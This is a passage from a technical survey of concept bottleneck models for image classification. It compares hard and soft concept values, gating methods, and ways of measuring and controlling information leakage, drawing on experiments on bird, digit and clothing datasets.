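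Panousis and Marcos later trained Sparse-CBM with CUB's 312 original attributes as its concepts. Only about 10% of the concepts it used for an image were annotated as present, roughly the same share as picking attributes at random would give. They caution that this setting may be unfavourable because the method was designed for large, automatically generated concept lists.

Their own experiments compare three gates. The ℓ₁ gate is an ordinary sigmoid with a penalty on its size. The ℓ₀ gate stretches a relaxed draw beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it, so it can be exactly 0 or 1. The Bernoulli gate uses plain relaxed draws. All three learn from the label loss and a penalty on open gates, without concept annotations. The table shows results on CUB using the larger of two CLIP models, with concept scores from either a trained predictor or CLIP itself.

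| Gate | Concept scores | Label accuracy | Concepts kept per image | Kept concepts that are present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ | trained predictor | 77.3% | 5.9% | 47.4% |
| ℓ₀ | trained predictor | 80.0% | 15.7% | 33.9% |
| Bernoulli | trained predictor | 77.5% | 3.4% | 53.8% |
| ℓ₁ | CLIP | 68.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| ℓ₀ | CLIP | 83.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Bernoulli | CLIP | 76.4% | 4.4% | 18.2% |

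The ℓ₀ gates gave the best label accuracy, but they also kept several times as many concepts. Panousis and Marcos found similar accuracies when the gates kept similar numbers of concepts. The penalties also differ between the methods, so the table doesn't show the effect of the estimator alone. The gates multiply soft concept scores, so the label predictor still receives fractions.

The last column shows that training with a label gradient and no concept loss can lead a model to select concepts that are absent from the image. For a photograph of a cactus wren, the CLIP model with ℓ₀ gates selected 27 concepts, but only 2 were present. An open gate in such a model means that the concept's score helps identify the species, so a person who reads it as "this bird has the property" will usually be wrong.

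Kalampalikis and colleagues compared hard and soft concept values, using the straight-through estimator for the hard ones. They trained each model five times on two versions of a clothing dataset, one of which has extra concepts for the season. Without the season concepts, the soft model predicted the label with 92.4% accuracy and the hard model with 92.2%. With the season concepts, label accuracy was 92.4% for the soft model and 91.3% for the hard model, and the hard model's concept accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower.

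They suggest that soft values are easier to optimise. But they tuned each model separately, and on the version with season concepts the soft model had 128 internal values across its concepts and side-channel, while the hard one had 43. This difference in size could explain some of the gap. The experiment also used only one estimator, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from biased gradients.

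Researchers have tested temperature even less. Panousis and Marcos fixed it at 0.1, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues don't give a value. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares versions with and without a learnable temperature, but for sparsemax, a function that gives many concepts a weight of exactly 0. Without the learnable temperature, the model couldn't control how many concepts it used. This result doesn't carry over to Gumbel-Softmax, because the temperature in sparsemax controls how concepts are selected and adds no random bits.

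Results from autoencoders may not carry over either. Their codes have no annotations, so everything they learn depends on the estimated gradient. In a CBM with a large λ, the concept loss supplies an exact gradient for every named concept, so errors in the label gradient should matter less. This could be tested directly in a small CBM. With ten concepts, computing the exact label gradient takes only 1,024 evaluations of a small label predictor per input.

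## When are soft concepts the better choice?

Soft concepts have a clear advantage when uncertainty about a concept is evidence about the label, because a single binary value can't express it. They also help researchers find gaps in a concept set. If a soft model outperforms a hard one, it may be using information that the concepts don't cover. Some researchers argue that a model needs leakage whenever concepts are missing, but the main experiment behind that argument supports adding an extra channel for information outside the concept set, which a hard model can also have.

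### When uncertainty predicts the label

A hybrid of two duck species often looks intermediate. Suppose one parent species has a dark bill and the other a pale one. A concept predictor might give "dark bill" a probability near 1 for the first species, near 0 for the second and near 0.5 for the hybrid. The 0.5 identifies the hybrid, but thresholding turns it into 0 or 1, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish the hybrid from one of its parents.

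Averaging over random draws doesn't solve this problem. If the label predictor gives "hybrid" a probability of q₁ when the concept is 1 and q₀ when it is 0, the average for a concept with probability p is p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀. This average is linear in p, so it can't peak in the middle. To recognise the hybrid from this concept, the label predictor has to receive p itself.

Lockhart and colleagues (2022) tried to keep this kind of uncertainty while removing leaked information. They used Monte Carlo dropout. Standard dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step, but only during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching at prediction time, so the same input gives a slightly different logit on each pass. They thresholded the logit on every pass and gave the label predictor the average of the resulting zeros and ones.

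Suppose dropout makes a logit vary around its usual value with a standard deviation of 0.5. Logits of 2 and 4 then exceed zero on practically every pass, so their hard values both average 1.00, whereas the sigmoid would give 0.88 and 0.98. A logit of 0.2 exceeds zero on about 66% of passes. Averaging therefore keeps differences between logits near the decision boundary but loses them far from it. More noise can keep some of the difference between the larger logits. With a standard deviation of 1, a logit of 2 averages 0.98 and a logit of 4 averages 1.00.

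Lockhart and colleagues tested the method on artificial points and handwritten digits. In the overlapping-clusters test, all points with label 0 come from a region where the concept is impossible to determine, and all points with label 1 come from one where it is clear. In the separate-clusters test, described earlier, the concept is always clear but provides no information about the label. The table shows label accuracy.

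| Test | One thresholded value | Average of thresholded values | Average of probabilities | One probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate clusters | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Overlapping clusters | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Ambiguous clusters | 48.6% | 59.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Digits without 3s and 4s | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| All digits | 59.6% | 59.8% | 62.7% | 64.2% |

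Averaging thresholded values worked as intended on the first two tests. Accuracy stayed at chance for the separate clusters and rose to 95.2% for the overlapping ones, although individual runs ranged from 70% to 100%. Averaging the probabilities instead left most of the leakage, so dropout alone isn't enough to remove it.

The gain was much smaller for the ambiguous clusters. Lockhart and colleagues say that the uncertain points in this test share a label, but according to the cluster centres they print, the two middle clusters have opposite labels. If those centres are right, knowing that a concept is uncertain would reveal little about the label.

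The digit experiment showed no gain. The concepts "is 3" and "is 4" determine whether a digit is odd or even for a fifth of all digits, and the model has to guess for the rest. This allows 60% accuracy, and both thresholded versions reached about that level.

Lockhart and colleagues describe the averaged values as free of leaked information, but that depends on how leakage is defined. In the overlapping-clusters test, the true concept appears to carry no information about the label. An accuracy of 95.2% on two equally common labels leaves at most 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the averages must carry at least 0.72 bits beyond what the true concept provides. Under Makonnen and colleagues' definition, all of that would be leakage. The same information can therefore be both useful uncertainty and leakage, so removing the leakage can also remove the useful uncertainty.

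### The accuracy gap as a diagnostic

If soft values predict the label better than hard ones, there may be a problem with the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggested this check in 2021 and gave two possible explanations for a gap. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, as "is 4" and "is 5" were for images without 4s or 5s, in which case the model needs new ones. Or they may be relevant but too coarse, in which case an expert could divide them. For example, if the score for "long bill" separates two species that both have long bills, it may reflect the bill's length. Replacing the concept with "fairly long bill" and "very long bill" would make that information explicit.

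A gap can also have other causes. In the earlier example where the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present, the concepts fully determine the label, yet thresholding still loses accuracy when both are uncertain. The training method also matters: Galliamov and colleagues' soft bird models outperformed the hard ones only under joint training. A fair diagnostic must therefore keep the concept predictor fixed and train the same kind of label classifier on its soft and hard outputs.

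In their 2026 audit of CUB models, Saralajew and colleagues fit one linear classifier to a trained model's continuous concept scores and another to the binary versions, and call the difference in accuracy the encoding gap. They also subtract the first classifier's accuracy from the model's. A positive result, which they call a bypass gap, suggests that the model predicts labels partly from something other than its concept scores. This test could detect the problem in a model such as ECBM, which showed almost no leakage in Skirzyński and colleagues' comparison because it predicts the label from the image.

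Saralajew and colleagues also tested CEM, which represents concepts as vectors, by comparing a classifier that used the vectors with one that used the concept scores. The classifier that used the vectors was more accurate by 5.3 percentage points with species-level concepts and by 16.3 points with annotations of individual photographs. The vectors therefore contain information about the species that a person reading the scores would not see. Part of the gap may be due to the vectors' size, since a classifier with more inputs can fit finer distinctions.

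### Locating the leakage with decision trees

A single accuracy gap between hard and soft concepts can show that soft values help on some inputs, but not which ones. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) find those inputs by growing a decision tree on binary concepts and then checking where soft values can extend it.

They first train a concept predictor and, separately, a decision tree that predicts the label from the true concepts. Each path through the tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a leaf, a group of examples the tree doesn't divide further. A minimum leaf size prevents the tree from making very small groups.

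They then try to grow a small new tree from each leaf. The new tree receives calibrated probabilities for the concepts that the path has already used, and still receives the annotated zeros and ones for all other concepts. The minimum leaf size stays the same, so any useful split the new tree finds should come from the probabilities. To predict a label for a new input, the model follows the original tree to a leaf and then uses that leaf's extension, if it has one.

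The reduction in entropy from each new split serves as the estimate of leakage:

leakage ≈ H(Y_s) − (|s₁|/|s|) H(Y_s₁) − (|s₂|/|s|) H(Y_s₂),

where s is the group of examples in the leaf, s₁ and s₂ are the groups after the split, and |s| is the number of examples in s. Suppose a leaf holds 50 birds from each of two species, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a soft value splits them into groups of 45 and 5 in one direction and 5 and 45 in the other, each new group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the estimated leakage is 0.53 bits.

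In the bird experiment, the binary concepts left red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers in the same leaf. The extension separated them by the probability of "solid breast pattern", which was below 70% for the red-bellied species and higher for the red-headed one. A user can inspect this rule and, if it doesn't make sense to them, reject it and accept the most common species in the leaf as the prediction.

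A smaller test used only the digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts for their length, thickness and width. The original tree had 15 paths, and soft values from a separately trained concept predictor extended three of them. The table compares those three paths with the results from a jointly trained concept predictor.

| Path | Binary concepts only | Extension with separate training | Extension with joint training |
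| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 44.8% | 45.8% | 60.5% |
| 7 | 37.4% | 41.7% | none found |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% | 80.7% |

The split on path 14 used the probability of "large length" and had an estimated leakage of 0.23 bits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that this concept could benefit from more information, such as a finer division of lengths. With joint training, the corresponding split leaked 0.97 bits, and soft values extended six of the 15 paths. But jointly trained probabilities may encode the label, so they are a less reliable guide to which concept needs refining.

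Ragkousis and Parbhoo also added concept groups to the bird model step by step, and total leakage fell as the concept list became more complete. This supports using soft values to look for missing concepts.

The method recovers only part of the accuracy that soft values can provide. On birds with 45 concepts, the original tree was 46.5% accurate, the extended tree 47.4%, and a tree that could use soft values from the first question 55.6%. The extensions miss most of the gain because they only help with groups that binary concepts have already formed. The advantage is that the rest of the tree uses only binary concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo acknowledge that the merged trees become hard to inspect on very large datasets.

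### The case for benign leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. He proposes controlling leakage rather than eliminating it.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the model's representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, has a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. With R for all the residual parts together, the conditions are:

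- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual parts hold all the information about the label that the image has and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all concepts except i. The part that an intervention changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

Suppose the earlier classifier of cats and dogs, whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail", is given an additional unnamed value that is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. This value supplies the bit that the concepts lack. The leakage is benign because a person can correct "fur" without changing the unnamed value, whereas correcting the concept scores in the earlier example erases the bit encoded in them.

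To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

The extra term is the label loss after an intervention has replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The label predictor receives these true values, C, along with R, and the lowest loss it can reach is H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The dataset fixes H(Y|C), so minimising the loss maximises the information that R adds about Y beyond C. For CEM, the extra term added about 10% to the training time.

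Espinosa Zarlenga expects this loss to encourage localisation, though it doesn't enforce it directly, because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. If every training step includes the true concepts, the simplest solution is to read them where they are and use the residual only for what they lack. To test this, he trained a network with L_int but no concept loss, and treated 22 of its internal units as concepts. Its label accuracy improved when he set those units to the true concept values. The units also learned to predict their concepts without help, with an average AUC of 80.8%, where 50% is chance.

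### The test on birds with 22 concepts

The main experiment used 22 concepts from 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained soft CBM with a hybrid model that has 500 additional unnamed values and was trained with L_int. Both models used a linear label predictor.

| Measure | Independent soft CBM | Hybrid with 500 extra values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
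| Average concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The hybrid was almost 26 points more accurate and recognised the concepts about equally well. After several interventions, it was also more accurate than the soft CBM was with all 22 concepts set to their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two label predictors used the concepts similarly. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without L_int, the hybrid shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

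These results support adding a channel for missing information, but they aren't a comparison of soft and binary values. The less accurate model already uses soft concepts, and the gain comes from 500 values that aren't concepts. A hard model can also have such a channel, like the residual variables that Marcou and colleagues added to a stochastic CBM.

When concepts are missing, an ordinary soft CBM cannot meet the definition of benign leakage. It has only one number per concept, so intervening on every concept overwrites them all and leaves no residual. Consistent with this, in an additional test with nine AwA2 concepts, a joint soft CBM trained with L_int was more accurate than an independent one at first, but its accuracy fell as interventions replaced its scores.

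### What the tests can miss

The similar concept AUCs don't show that the concept scores are free of hidden codes. If cats score 0.9 for "fur", dogs 0.8 and lizards 0.1, the AUC is 100% because both furry animals outrank the lizards, but the score also separates cats from dogs.

The overlap in the largest weights has a similar limitation. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 2, and 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.1. The five largest weights all belong to concepts, but if every concept and unnamed value equals 1, the concepts contribute 10 to the label's score and the unnamed values contribute 50. The actual hybrid's 26-point lead shows that its unnamed values matter a great deal.

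Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a leaky model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions, but argues that a model without leakage offers at best the same partial explanation with much lower accuracy. He also argues that claims about lost interpretability can't be tested without an agreed definition of interpretability.

A year earlier, he had helped to propose one. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable to a person if the person, given the same inputs in their own terms, reaches the same result as the model. They require a complete concept set so that this can be checked in practice. A person who knows only the 22 bird concepts can't reproduce the hybrid's predictions, because those also depend on the 500 unnamed values. The definition treats interpretability as a matter of degree, so the hybrid counts as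 partly interpretable.

This standard also favours binary values over soft ones. A label predictor that receives 22 binary concepts has 4,194,304 possible inputs, so a computer could list its output for each one. Such a list is impossible with real-valued concepts.

Interventions can also fail in leaky models. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments with 22 bird concepts, correcting the concept predictions had almost no effect on several leaky models, including a joint CBM that passes on logits and a hybrid trained without L_int. With all 112 concepts, the same models did respond, though less than the independent CBM. Adding L_int restored the effect of interventions even with 22 concepts, so he attributes the problem to training rather than to leakage itself.

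Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to leakage. They report that their two leakage scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. The two positions are compatible if the effect of leakage depends on where the extra information is stored. Correcting a concept destroys extra information stored in its value, but not information stored alongside it.

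A separate channel also has risks. On a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with only about 20 images each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed values during training to keep the model from memorising the images. He also agrees the concern is legitimate that leaked information may include misleading correlations that fail on new data, but he considers this a general problem of neural networks.

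### Two fixed vectors for each concept

Another approach keeps the vectors of CEM but stops them from varying with the image. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Benign Leakage in Static Concept Embedding Models* (ICLR 2026) describes a model called StaticCEM, which uses vector quantisation to replace computed vectors with entries from a fixed list. The paper claims that keeping the vectors fixed at prediction time makes them resistant to leakage in theory.

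If each concept has one vector for "absent", v₀, and one for "present", v₁, the choice between them carries at most one bit, however long the vectors are. The chosen vector is v₀ + b(v₁ − v₀), where b is 0 or 1. A linear label predictor with weights w turns it into

w·v₀ + b × w·(v₁ − v₀),

which is a constant plus a single weight times b. The same label predictor could have received b directly. With two fixed vectors per concept, the model is therefore a hard CBM in a different form.

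With four vectors per concept, the limit would rise to two bits. A weighted mixture of v₀ and v₁ would pass on the weight, which is a soft concept again. Even with two vectors, the model selects between them based on the image. Barbiero and colleagues note that when a model selects from a fixed memory, a person can check every possible state in advance, but not which one the model will select for a new input. As with thresholded concepts, wrong selections can carry information about the label.

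StaticCEM adds some image information to its fixed concept vectors, because predictions from concepts alone may be less accurate than predictions from the whole image. It adds this information through a dot product with the fixed vectors, and a training penalty limits the amount. The dot product is a real number that varies with the image, so a concept can again carry more than one bit. The abstract reports accuracy that matches or exceeds the best existing methods, but only for the version with the added information.
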